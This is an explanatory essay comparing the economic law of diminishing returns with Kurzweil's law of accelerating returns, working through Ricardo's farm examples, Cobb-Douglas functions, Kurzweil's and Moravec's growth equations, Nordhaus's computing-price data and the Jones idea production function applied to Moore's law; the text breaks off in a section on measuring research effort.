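# Diminishing returns and accelerating returns in AI: can exponential progress fit standard economics?

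## What do diminishing returns and accelerating returns each claim?

Diminishing returns is an economic principle about production. If a producer keeps adding one input, such as labour, while the other inputs and the technology stay the same, each additional unit eventually adds less output than the one before. Accelerating returns is a claim about the history of technology, which the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil proposed as a "law" in 1999. Kurzweil holds that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the rate of progress rises over time. His main example is computing.

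Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep adding chips, electricity and researchers, and an economist would expect each addition to bring less than the last. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and methods improve, much as Kurzweil would expect. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the word "returns". Economists use it to mean the extra output from an extra unit of input, while Kurzweil uses it to mean improvements from one year to the next. The two claims can contradict each other only once someone specifies how inputs and technology change over time.

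### The law of diminishing returns and its origin on farmland

Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, a French administrator and later finance minister, stated the law of diminishing returns in 1767 while criticising a prize essay on taxation. The essayist had assumed a fixed proportion between farmers' spending and their harvest. Turgot replied, in a passage reproduced in Mises Daily's *The Brilliance of Turgot*, that one can never assume that doubling the spending will double the harvest. Past some point, each increase in spending brings in less, until further spending is useless or even harmful. On Mises Daily's reading, Turgot also allowed that extra spending may become more productive at first, which is why careful statements of the law include the word "eventually".

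*Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy* (Argemí 2002) traces two versions of the law of diminishing returns to different writers. In the extensive version, farmers run out of good land and move on to worse. In the intensive version, credited to Turgot, they put more labour and seed into the same field. The modern law descends from the intensive version, which is more general because it holds even when the quality of what the farmer adds does not decline. The tenth labourer may be as strong and skilled as the first and still add less to the harvest, because ten people now share the same field.

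High grain prices in Britain brought the idea back in 1815. Thomas Malthus, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent*, compared the soil to a large collection of machines of very unequal power. When someone invents a better machine for manufacturing, he argued, producers can build enough copies to replace all the old ones, and the price of the goods falls. Nobody can build copies of the best field. A growing country must therefore work its inferior "machines" too, and the last addition to the harvest costs more and more labour and capital even as manufactures get cheaper. (Software is an extreme case of what Malthus had in mind on the manufacturing side, since a copy costs next to nothing. The chips that run it are another matter.)

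Two years later David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, illustrated the law with numbers. A tenant spends £1,000 on a piece of land and harvests 100 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain). A second £1,000 on the same land brings 85 quarters more, and a third brings 75. In this example, each additional £1,000 adds less wheat than the one before, but the total harvest keeps rising, from 100 to 185 to 260 quarters.

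John Stuart Mill made the condition about technology explicit in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he wrote that the law of diminishing returns holds "in any given state of agricultural skill and knowledge". He compared the limit to an elastic band, whose pull a farmer feels long before it can stretch no further, rather than a wall that has no effect until one hits it.

The American economist Henry Carey objected that returns in farming rise, because settlers start on thin upland soils, which are easy to clear, and only later drain the rich river bottoms. Mill granted that this often happens in a newly settled country. He replied that the law of diminishing returns applies only after a certain stage of cultivation, and that in England or France the land still uncultivated was plainly not the most fertile. Carey had also insisted that the price of raw produce tends to rise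 as a community advances, which is hard to explain if each harvest takes proportionally less labour than the last.

Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that even the economists most responsible for the law of diminishing returns defined it loosely, offered weak proofs and rarely supplied evidence. A plausible mechanism comes from the German chemist Justus Liebig, who showed that a crop needs its nutrients in set proportions, so more of one does little good while another is missing. Some commentators took this as scientific proof of the law, though Argemí notes that others rejected it. The same reasoning applies to a factory where additional workers must share a given number of machines, and later economists extended the law from land to every input. Brue's criticism is still a reason to treat the law as a regularity to check case by case, including in AI training, because nobody can deduce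 from Ricardo's analysis of wheat farming how fast returns diminish there.

Diminishing marginal utility is a different principle with a similar name. It holds that a consumer values each additional unit of a good less than the one before. In Turgot's example, a hungry hunter values a piece of game more than a bearskin, but only until he has eaten. The principle does not describe how much a field or a factory produces.

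### Marginal product, elasticity and returns to scale

Economists write the relation between inputs and output as a production function. The best-known form takes its name from the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who presented it at a meeting in 1927. According to Biddle (2012), the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had proposed the formula earlier, and the novelty lay in using it to estimate the relation from manufacturing statistics. A simple example is

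Y = K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. Suppose that a firm starts with 100 units of each and then repeatedly doubles its capital while its workforce stays the same.

| Capital | Labour | Output | Extra output per 100 units of added capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 200 | 100 | 123 | 23 |
| 400 | 100 | 152 | 14 |
| 800 | 100 | 187 | 9 |

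The last column shows an average marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input when nothing else changes. Diminishing marginal returns means only that the marginal product falls as the input grows, as it does here from row to row. Output has no ceiling in this formula, but to double it with capital alone, the firm needs about ten times as much capital.

Elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows a one percent change in an input. In a Cobb-Douglas function it equals the exponent, here 0.3 for capital. Because the exponent is constant, every doubling of capital raises output by about 23 percent, even though each additional machine adds less than the last. So two people can look at the table and disagree without either making a mistake, if one counts machines and the other counts doublings. Much of the argument over AI has this form, because AI developers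 usually plot computation in multiples of ten.

Returns to scale, by contrast, describe how output changes when all inputs rise in the same proportion. An economy can have increasing returns to scale even when every input has diminishing returns. If the firm doubles both capital and labour, output is multiplied by 2^0.3 × 2^0.7, which is exactly 2. Returns to scale are constant in this case because the exponents add up to one. If the exponent on capital is 0.4 instead, the sum is 1.1 and doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.14, so returns to scale are increasing. But doubling capital alone multiplies output by only about 1.32, and the marginal product of capital still falls as capital grows.

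### Moving along a curve and shifting it

When everything else is unchanged, the curve of output against one input rises and flattens. Adding more of the input moves a producer along this curve, while an invention that yields more output from the same inputs shifts the whole curve upward. The law of diminishing returns describes only movement along the curve, not how often or how far the curve shifts.

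Ricardo worked through an example of such a shift. Four equal portions of capital on a farm yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, a total of 340. After an improvement, such as better manure or adding turnips to the crop rotation, the same four portions yield 125, 115, 105 and 95, a total of 440. Returns still diminish by ten quarters at each step, but the first three portions now yield 345 quarters, so the farmer can withdraw the fourth and still harvest slightly more than before the improvement.

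His numbers also show how a historical record can mislead. If a farmer employed two portions of capital before the improvement and three after it, the last portion would have brought in 90 quarters before and 105 after. Someone with only the farm's accounts might conclude that returns to capital increase, although they diminish both before and after the improvement. The same mistake is possible with any data in which inputs and technology grow together, as they have in AI.

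In the formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, the multiplier A stands for technology. If A rises by a quarter, so does output at every combination of capital and labour. Mill described the long-run course of farming as a contest between "two antagonizing principles", diminishing returns and what he called the progress of civilization. The second included new crops, railways, and better iron smelting, which made ploughs cheaper. Malthus thought that improvements in farming were seldom large enough to offset the use of poorer land. Mill was less sure, and allowed that they could hold costs in check for long periods. Which of them was right depends on the speed of improvement, which the law of diminishing returns does not specify.

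Telling a shift from a movement is harder with real data. In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow proposed measuring the shift as a residual, the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of capital and labour. This works if returns to scale are constant and markets are competitive, according to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*. Under those conditions, a change in customers' demand should not affect the residual. In a great many industries it does, which the paper attributes mainly to increasing returns and market power. Sember recounts in *The Solow-Pasinetti debate on the measurement of productivity* that the Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti rejected the distinction between shifts and movements altogether. He tied this objection to the differences in kind between capital and labour.

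Pasinetti's doubt is partly justified for computing. A company that replaces its old chips with the same number of faster ones acquires more capital and better technology at once. An analyst who measures capital in chips will record a shift of the curve, while one who measures it in calculations per second will record a movement along it. The distinction still holds, but only if the analyst states the unit and uses it consistently.

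### Three shapes of growth

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate is constant, even if that rate is only one percent a century. In ordinary speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". The percentage growth rate and how it changes are the important things to measure.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate is constant, so that the quantity doubles at regular intervals. It is sub-exponential when the rate falls over time; the simplest example is adding the same amount every year. It is hyperbolic when the rate rises as the quantity grows, strongly enough for the formula to become infinite at a finite date. The table shows a quantity under each pattern, starting at 100 and initially growing 10 percent a year.

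| Year | Sub-exponential (fixed amount added) | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 4 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 6 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

If x is the quantity as a multiple of its starting value, the yearly increase is 0.1 in the sub-exponential column, 0.1 × x in the exponential column and 0.1 × x² in the hyperbolic column. In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate is proportional to x, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, and the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 10. No physical quantity can do this, so a hyperbolic fit to past data must eventually fail. In an intermediate case, the growth rate rises without limit but slowly enough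 that the quantity stays finite at every date.

The three columns differ by only a few percent after two years, so an observer with noisy measurements could not tell them apart by then, even though they imply very different futures.

Diminishing returns are compatible with more than one of these shapes. If the Cobb-Douglas firm described earlier keeps its workforce constant and doubles its capital every year, its output grows by 23 percent a year, which is exponential growth despite diminishing returns. If it instead adds the same number of machines every year, its output grows sub-exponentially. Diminishing returns determine how much slower output grows than the input, but the shape of output growth also depends on what keeps the input growing and on whether the curve shifts.

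### What "exponential AI progress" can refer to

The claim that AI progress is exponential can refer to any of four quantities. One is inputs, meaning the computation, money or research labour that goes into AI. A firm can increase these exponentially for as long as it can pay for them, and their growth alone does not show what the firm gets in return.

Another is capability, meaning what the resulting systems can do. The shape of its growth depends partly on how it is measured. A score out of 100 cannot grow exponentially for long, however much the system improves. In the usual Elo system for rating chess players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly by its rating, while its odds against an unchanging opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 percent a year. Both descriptions fit the program's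 play equally well.

Price is a third candidate. The cost of a given calculation, or of a task that AI can already do, may halve at regular intervals whether the most advanced systems improve slowly or improve quickly at ever greater expense. Economic output, the goods and services that people produce with the help of AI, is a fourth. Computation is one of many inputs to output, so the elasticity matters again. If output had an elasticity of 0.05 with respect to computation, a figure chosen only for illustration, then doubling the world's computation every year, with everything else unchanged, would raise output by about 3.5 percent a year. Over a decade, computation would grow a thousandfold and output would grow by about 41 percent.

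## What is Kurzweil's argument, and where does it meet diminishing returns?

Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and expanded it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and sees the same feedback in both, with existing tools helping to create better ones. In the essay, he gives the example of computer-aided design, in which engineers use existing computers to design the next generation of computers.

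In a second feedback, people put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and Kurzweil argues that this increases the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method has a limit. Its performance follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears that limit. He calls such a method a paradigm and argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, so the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

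So Kurzweil's argument is compatible with diminishing returns. If engineers work steadily on vacuum tubes and performance flattens, each year of work adds less than the last, much like each further £1,000 spent on Ricardo's farm. A new paradigm shifts the whole curve, as Ricardo's turnips did. Kurzweil claims that these shifts are frequent and large enough to keep overall performance growing at a constant or rising percentage rate.

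The succession of S-curves cannot guarantee this by itself. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every 20 years and has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last. Computing then grows by about 41 percent a year over the long run. If each ceiling is only ten times higher, growth is about 12 percent a year. Growth also slows if each new paradigm takes longer to arrive than the last.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying to each decade the rate reached at its end gives that figure, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The larger problem is that "year of progress" isn't defined in a way that lets anyone count such years. Kurzweil does have a unit for computing, calculations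 per second for $1,000, so the argument can be checked there.

### The equations

Kurzweil's essay contains a small mathematical model. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers:

V = C1 × W

increase in W per year = C2 × V

C1 and C2 are constants. Putting the first equation into the second, the yearly increase in knowledge is C1 × C2 × W. W therefore grows exponentially, and V along with it. (The stock of knowledge has to start above zero, or nothing ever happens.)

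When Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, though, the points bent upward even on a scale where exponential growth is a straight line. He read off a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To account for this he added a third quantity, N, the spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

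increase in W per year = C2 × N × V

The growth rate of V is now C1 × C2 × N, so it is proportional to spending. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and V follows what Kurzweil calls a double exponential. The solution printed in the essay contains an error. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², for which the growth rate rises only by a fixed amount each year. But the curve Kurzweil fits to his data is a true double exponential, with a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000.

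A double exponential grows faster than an exponential but slower than a hyperbolic curve, and V never becomes infinite. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the period when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinity.

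The roboticist Hans Moravec changed the first equation and got a model in which computing power becomes infinite in a finite time. In an exchange with Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge, published as *Singularity Math Trialogue*, he made computing power an exponential function of knowledge, V = e^W. An argument in Kurzweil's own essay supports this choice. A better circuit and a better processor design each multiply a computer's speed, so their effects compound. As long as humans do all the research, knowledge grows by a steady amount each year and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so V grows at a rate proportional to V², which is hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil kept the linear equation, which he describes in his essay as conservative.

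Critics sometimes attack the hyperbolic version when they mean to attack Kurzweil's. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* presents a calculation in which technology doubles in roughly eight hours after about 27 years, and treats the result as absurd. Those figures fit a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to computing, the doubling time 27 years after 2000 is still about ten months.

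Kurzweil's disagreement with Moravec is partly about the units of knowledge. Moravec's equation follows from counting inventions, each of which multiplies speed, while Kurzweil's follows from measuring knowledge by the speed achieved. Since nobody can measure W directly, it is more useful to ask how the growth rate of V depends on V and N, for which records exist.

### If each unit of computing adds less knowledge

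Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on his second equation, which assumes that each unit of computing adds the same amount of knowledge, no matter how much computing researchers already use. An economist would doubt this assumption because of the law of diminishing returns.

A more general model keeps V proportional to W but makes the yearly increase in knowledge proportional to (N × V)^b. With b = 1, this is Kurzweil's model. With b = 0.5, researchers need four times the computation to make discoveries twice as fast. The table shows V for both values of b, with constant spending and with spending that grows 5 percent a year. In each case, V starts at 1 and initially grows 10 percent a year.

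| Year | Constant spending, b = 1 | Constant spending, b = 0.5 | Growing spending, b = 1 | Growing spending, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 31 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 10 |
| 40 | 55 | 9.0 | 354,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 148 | 12 | 5.2 billion | 36 |

With constant spending and b = 0.5, V equals (1 + 0.05t)². V keeps rising, but its growth rate halves to 5 percent after 20 years and continues to fall. The growth rate falls for any b below one, though more slowly the closer b is to one. At b = 0.9, V is about 1,000 after a century, compared with 22,000 under Kurzweil's assumption.

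If spending grows at a steady rate, V grows exponentially again. Its growth rate settles at b/(1 − b) times that of spending, so with b = 0.5 it grows at the same rate as spending, 5 percent a year. Because the growth rate levels off, V no longer grows double exponentially. The same is true with b = 0.9, although V's growth rate would then settle at nine times that of spending.

The other equation could offset diminishing returns at this step. If V rose with the square of knowledge, b = 0.5 would again give plain exponential growth at constant spending. With Moravec's V = e^W, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date for any b above zero. The outcome therefore depends on the return over the whole loop, from computing to knowledge and back to computing.

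### Two centuries of computing prices

The best historical check is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), by an economist with no stake in the singularity. Nordhaus assembled data on 253 computing devices, starting with clerks who added by hand. He measured how fast each could carry out standard tasks and at what cost, including operating costs where they mattered. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell about seven-trillionfold between 1850 and 2006.

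Almost all of the fall in the price of computing came after about 1944, when Nordhaus finds a sharp break in the trend. His regression shows no clear trend before 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. The rates of decline after the break, converted from his logarithmic figures to ordinary percentages, are as follows.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
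|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

These numbers strongly support the claim that computing improved exponentially for a very long time. Nordhaus knew of no other good or service with a comparable record. The numbers are much weaker evidence of steady acceleration. Progress jumped in the 1940s, slowed for three decades, jumped again in the mid-1980s and then eased a little. A smooth curve drawn from 1900 to 2000 bends upward mainly because progress was so slow in the first half of the century.

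Kurzweil and Nordhaus also disagree about the period from 1910 to 1950. Kurzweil's doubling every three years amounts to a ten-thousandfold improvement, while Nordhaus's regression implies roughly a twelvefold one, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus warns that the early data are crude and that estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size would not close the gap.

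The accelerations also do not consistently coincide with changes of paradigm. The break of the 1940s coincides with relays, vacuum tubes and the stored program. But the slowest and fastest postwar decades both came after the microprocessor arrived in 1971, and Nordhaus stresses that the gains in the last three decades of his series came from improving one basic design.

His figures also allow a test of the assumption that returns do not diminish. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to spending on computation. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. Since their share rose 23-fold and the capital stock itself also grew, the growth rate of V should have risen at least 23-fold. Measured logarithmically, it rose by about a third, from 45 to 61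 percent a year.

The test is rough because a stock of equipment differs from yearly spending, and because perhaps only a small and changing part of the world's computation ever helped anyone design a computer. Still, it is hard to see how correcting for these problems could make the evidence fit b = 1. When b is below one, the model roughly predicts a growth rate that stays in the same range while spending multiplies.

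The second exponential has its own limit. Another 23-fold rise would take computing to about half of the capital stock, so a third is impossible. Eventually, spending on computation can grow no faster than the economy.

Nordhaus suggests that as the cost of computation fell, its marginal productivity probably fell by a similar proportion. In standard economics, people keep buying calculations until the last one is worth only what it costs, so when calculations become nearly free, people use many of them for purposes worth almost nothing. Kurzweil's measure counts all these calculations equally.

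### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the argument on different grounds in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long passages from the article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns only extrapolates from past rates, which are not guaranteed to continue. They also argued that human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware, and that nobody could write that software without first understanding human cognition scientifically.

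They thought this understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the work gets harder as knowledge accumulates. This is a claim about diminishing returns in research. In the model above, it means that b is well below one, at least for the kind of knowledge that matters.

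Kurzweil replies by comparing his law to thermodynamics. No one can predict the path of a single gas particle, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual research projects and the overall trend. The comparison shows that a trend can be regular when its parts are not, but it doesn't show which trend to expect. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from assumptions about its particles and repeat the experiment at will, whereas the history of technology has happened only once, and its projects share funders, suppliers and ideas.

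Allen objected that such laws hold only until they stop, and Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused one paradigm with the longer trajectory. Vacuum tubes did eventually stop shrinking, but as that limit approached, pressure grew to find the next method. This explains well why people look for a successor, but whether they find one, and how soon, depends on what is physically possible.

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design cannot be as complex as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome specifies it with only tens of millions of bytes of information. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore contain enormous repetition. This limits the length of a description of the design, but not the effort needed to find it, since even a short proof can take centuries to discover.

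Events have supported Kurzweil more than his critics on this point, though not quite for the reason he gave. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps and lists three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, and building something equivalent from scratch. Developers of large language models have progressed by the third route, training networks on large amounts of text, while neuroscience is still far from a full account of the brain. So the brake that Allen and Greaves described did not hold AI back as they expected. But evidence from several industries, where finding new ideas takes more and more researchers, supports the general idea that research gets harder as it advances.

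### Milestones and S-curves chosen after the fact

Kurzweil's case for technology as a whole rests on a list of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil says that the time between salient events gets shorter.

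The problem is how to choose the salient events. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history and divide it more finely. Someone who picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on will find that each gap is a tenth of the one before, whatever happened in between. Events on the list will also seem to come faster as they approach the date it was written. The title of Kevin Kelly's essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", to which Kurzweil replied in 2006, summarizes this point.

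*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that have violated the law. Passenger aircraft are an obvious candidate, because their cruising speed rose quickly until the jets of the 1960s and has hardly changed since. One could reply that aircraft are a single paradigm whose successor has yet to appear, but if a flat stretch can always count as a pause between S-curves, no record of stagnation could count against the law.

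The S-curves are open to the same doubt. Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five stages, while Nordhaus divides it into seven, several of which overlap by years. Innovation in a single field often accelerates until an inflection point and then slows, so LePoire asks in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* whether the global trend is also one large S-curve. Before the inflection point, an S-curve looks much the same as an exponential. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, and he expects this limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries, so he and LePoire differ mainly over when the slowdown will come.

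Data from after 2001 avoid the problem of selection, because Kurzweil could not have seen them when he fitted his curve. That curve has a doubling time of about 11 months by 2022. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found slower progress than in the 1990s. For ordinary processors, averaged over four benchmarks, the price of computation fell by about 19 percent a year between 2005 and 2015 and by only 3 percent a year after that. The price per calculation fell faster for graphics processors, the highly parallel chips on which developers train AI. It dropped by about 28 percent a year up to 2015 and by 17 percent a year from then to 2022, which is a halving every 3.7 years. A new kind of chip took over as the old kind flattened, much as Kurzweil predicted, but the doubling time became longer instead of shorter.

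## How can growth stay exponential when each input has diminishing returns?

Income per person in the United States has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, on average, for two centuries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, count this among the regularities on which economists built growth theory. Solow's 1956 growth model shows that adding machines cannot sustain this growth, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Lasting growth must therefore come from better technology. Economists have argued ever since about what keeps technology improving, and an influential answer is that people keep putting more effort into research.

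### Why investment alone cannot sustain growth

In Solow's model, people save a fixed share of their income every year and invest it in capital, while a fixed share of the existing capital wears out. With a constant workforce,

yearly change in capital = s × Y − δ × K

where s is the share of income saved and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out. The table applies this to the Cobb-Douglas function used earlier, with an exponent of 0.3 on capital. People save 20 percent of income, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and technology does not change.

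| Year | Capital per worker | Income per worker | Yearly investment | Yearly wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 372 | 148 | 30 | 19 |
| 40 | 541 | 166 | 33 | 27 |
| 60 | 631 | 174 | 35 | 32 |
| 100 | 701 | 179 | 36 | 35 |
| Limit | 725 | 181 | 36 | 36 |

Wear grows in proportion to capital, while investment grows in proportion to income, which rises by only 23 percent when capital doubles. So wear catches up with investment, and from then on people need all their savings to replace old machines. Income grows by 4.5 percent a year at first and by less than 1 percent after 20 years, and it never passes 181.

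Saving more raises the limit on income per worker but does not remove it. If people save 40 percent of their income instead of 20, income per worker eventually levels off at 244. They cannot keep doubling the share they save, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

Now suppose that technology, the multiplier A, improves by 1 percent a year. Income rises by 1 percent directly, and the higher income pays for more investment, so capital no longer falls behind. Capital and income per worker end up growing at the same rate, which has to satisfy g = 1 + 0.3 × g, so g is about 1.43 percent. Nearly a third of this growth comes from additional capital in the accounting sense, but it would die out if technology stopped improving. (The conclusion assumes that machines cannot replace workers too easily. Models in which they can behave differently.)

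### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Solow took the growth of technology as given. In 1990, the economist Paul Romer treated it as the product of deliberate research. His argument depends on ideas being non-rival, which means that many people can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can use ploughs built to the same design, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time.

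A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and hiring a second workforce, without inventing its product again. Capital and labour together therefore have constant returns to scale at a given level of technology. If technology doubles too, output quadruples in the formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. So all three together have increasing returns to scale, even though capital and labour each have diminishing marginal returns.

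This leaves no output to pay for research in a competitive market. Each input earns its marginal product, so with these exponents capital receives 30 percent of output and labour 70 percent. By the same rule the inventors of A would be owed another 100 percent, but capital and labour already receive all the output. Research therefore needs another source of income, such as patents or public money. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nordhaus that innovating firms keep only about 2 percent of the value they create.

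Non-rivalry explains how a few researchers can raise the income of a whole population, but not whether a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Romer assumed that they can. In 1995 Charles Jones, another American economist, pointed out that under this assumption, growth should accelerate as the number of researchers rises. The number of researchers had risen greatly, but productivity growth had not accelerated.

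### The idea production function

Jones's more general equation has become the standard one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it in nearly this form:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its increase per year, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort at a given time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles what they discover in a year. If λ is below 1, discoveries less than double, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

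The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth a given research team can achieve. The team still adds the same absolute amount every year, but to a larger total. If β is between 0 and 1, existing technology helps researchers make larger absolute gains, but not large enough to keep the percentage rate constant. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink, a pattern economists compare to fishing out a pond.

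| Value of β | Growth if research effort is constant | Growth if research effort rises exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Fades: the growth rate falls towards zero | Settles at a steady exponential rate |
| 0 (Romer) | Steady exponential growth | Accelerates |
| Below 0 | Accelerates, to infinity at a finite date | Accelerates, to infinity sooner |

With constant research effort, β values of 1, 0 and −1 reproduce the sub-exponential, exponential and hyperbolic columns of the earlier table of growth shapes. Growth is exponential in that case only if β is exactly zero.

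With rising effort, it no longer is. Let research effort grow at the rate g_R and technology at the rate g_A. The numerator R^λ then grows at λ × g_R and the denominator A^β at β × g_A. The growth rate of technology is constant only if these are equal, so

g_A = λ × g_R / β

If technology grows faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, and technology's growth rate falls. If technology grows more slowly, its growth rate rises. So for any positive β, technology eventually grows at a steady exponential rate, as long as research effort keeps growing exponentially.

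Suppose that λ is 1, β is 2 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Technology then grows exponentially at 2 percent a year indefinitely, although the percentage improvement per researcher falls by about 4 percent a year. These diminishing returns are visible only when technology growth is compared with research effort.

The growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. If the same economy doubles its number of researchers once, and the number then resumes its old growth, technology grows faster for a while. Its growth rate then returns to 2 percent, and its level ends up about 41 percent higher than it would have been.

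The version of Kurzweil's model with diminishing returns to computing is a special case in which λ = b and β = 1 − b. When research effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so λ/β is also the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. This number is the return to research, r.

### Moore's law as a case of rising research effort

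The main evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not count as more effort. In the various industries, products and firms they studied, research effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply.

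Computer chips are their best-known case. Keeping Moore's law going eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That figure is enough to estimate the ratio of β to λ. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, a doubling every two years amounts to about 21.5 doublings, or a three-millionfold increase. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, roughly one every ten years. Continuously compounded, transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year and effort by 6.7 percent. Putting both into the formula,

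35 = λ × 6.7 / β

so λ/β, the return to research, is about 5.2. If λ is 1, then β is about 0.19. Each doubling of density made the next percentage gain about 14 percent harder to achieve, and 21.5 such steps multiply to 18.

By this measure, diminishing returns in chip research were mild, but they were present throughout one of the longest exponential trends in the history of technology, and the industry offset them by hiring. A broader measure of computing gives a similar value. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hardware improvements have multiplied computation per dollar by about 1.5 a year for six decades. With the same growth in effort, β would be about 0.17. At the slower pace that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors after 2015, β would be about 0.36.

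For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek report that the estimate of Bloom and colleagues corresponds to a β of about 3, so each doubling of technology would make the next percentage gain eight times as hard. Ideas may well be getting harder to find far faster in the rest of the economy than in chips, but the difference in β does not by itself show this, because the value of β depends on the unit of A. An engineer who counted the transistors along one edge of a chip, which is the square root of the number on its surface, would get 0.39 instead of 0.19 from the same history, though the sign of β would stay the same.

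### Doubts about how to measure research effort

Research effort is much harder to count than transistors. A chip company's research budget also pays for work that has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip, so growth in the budget could overstate growth in the effort behind Moore's law.

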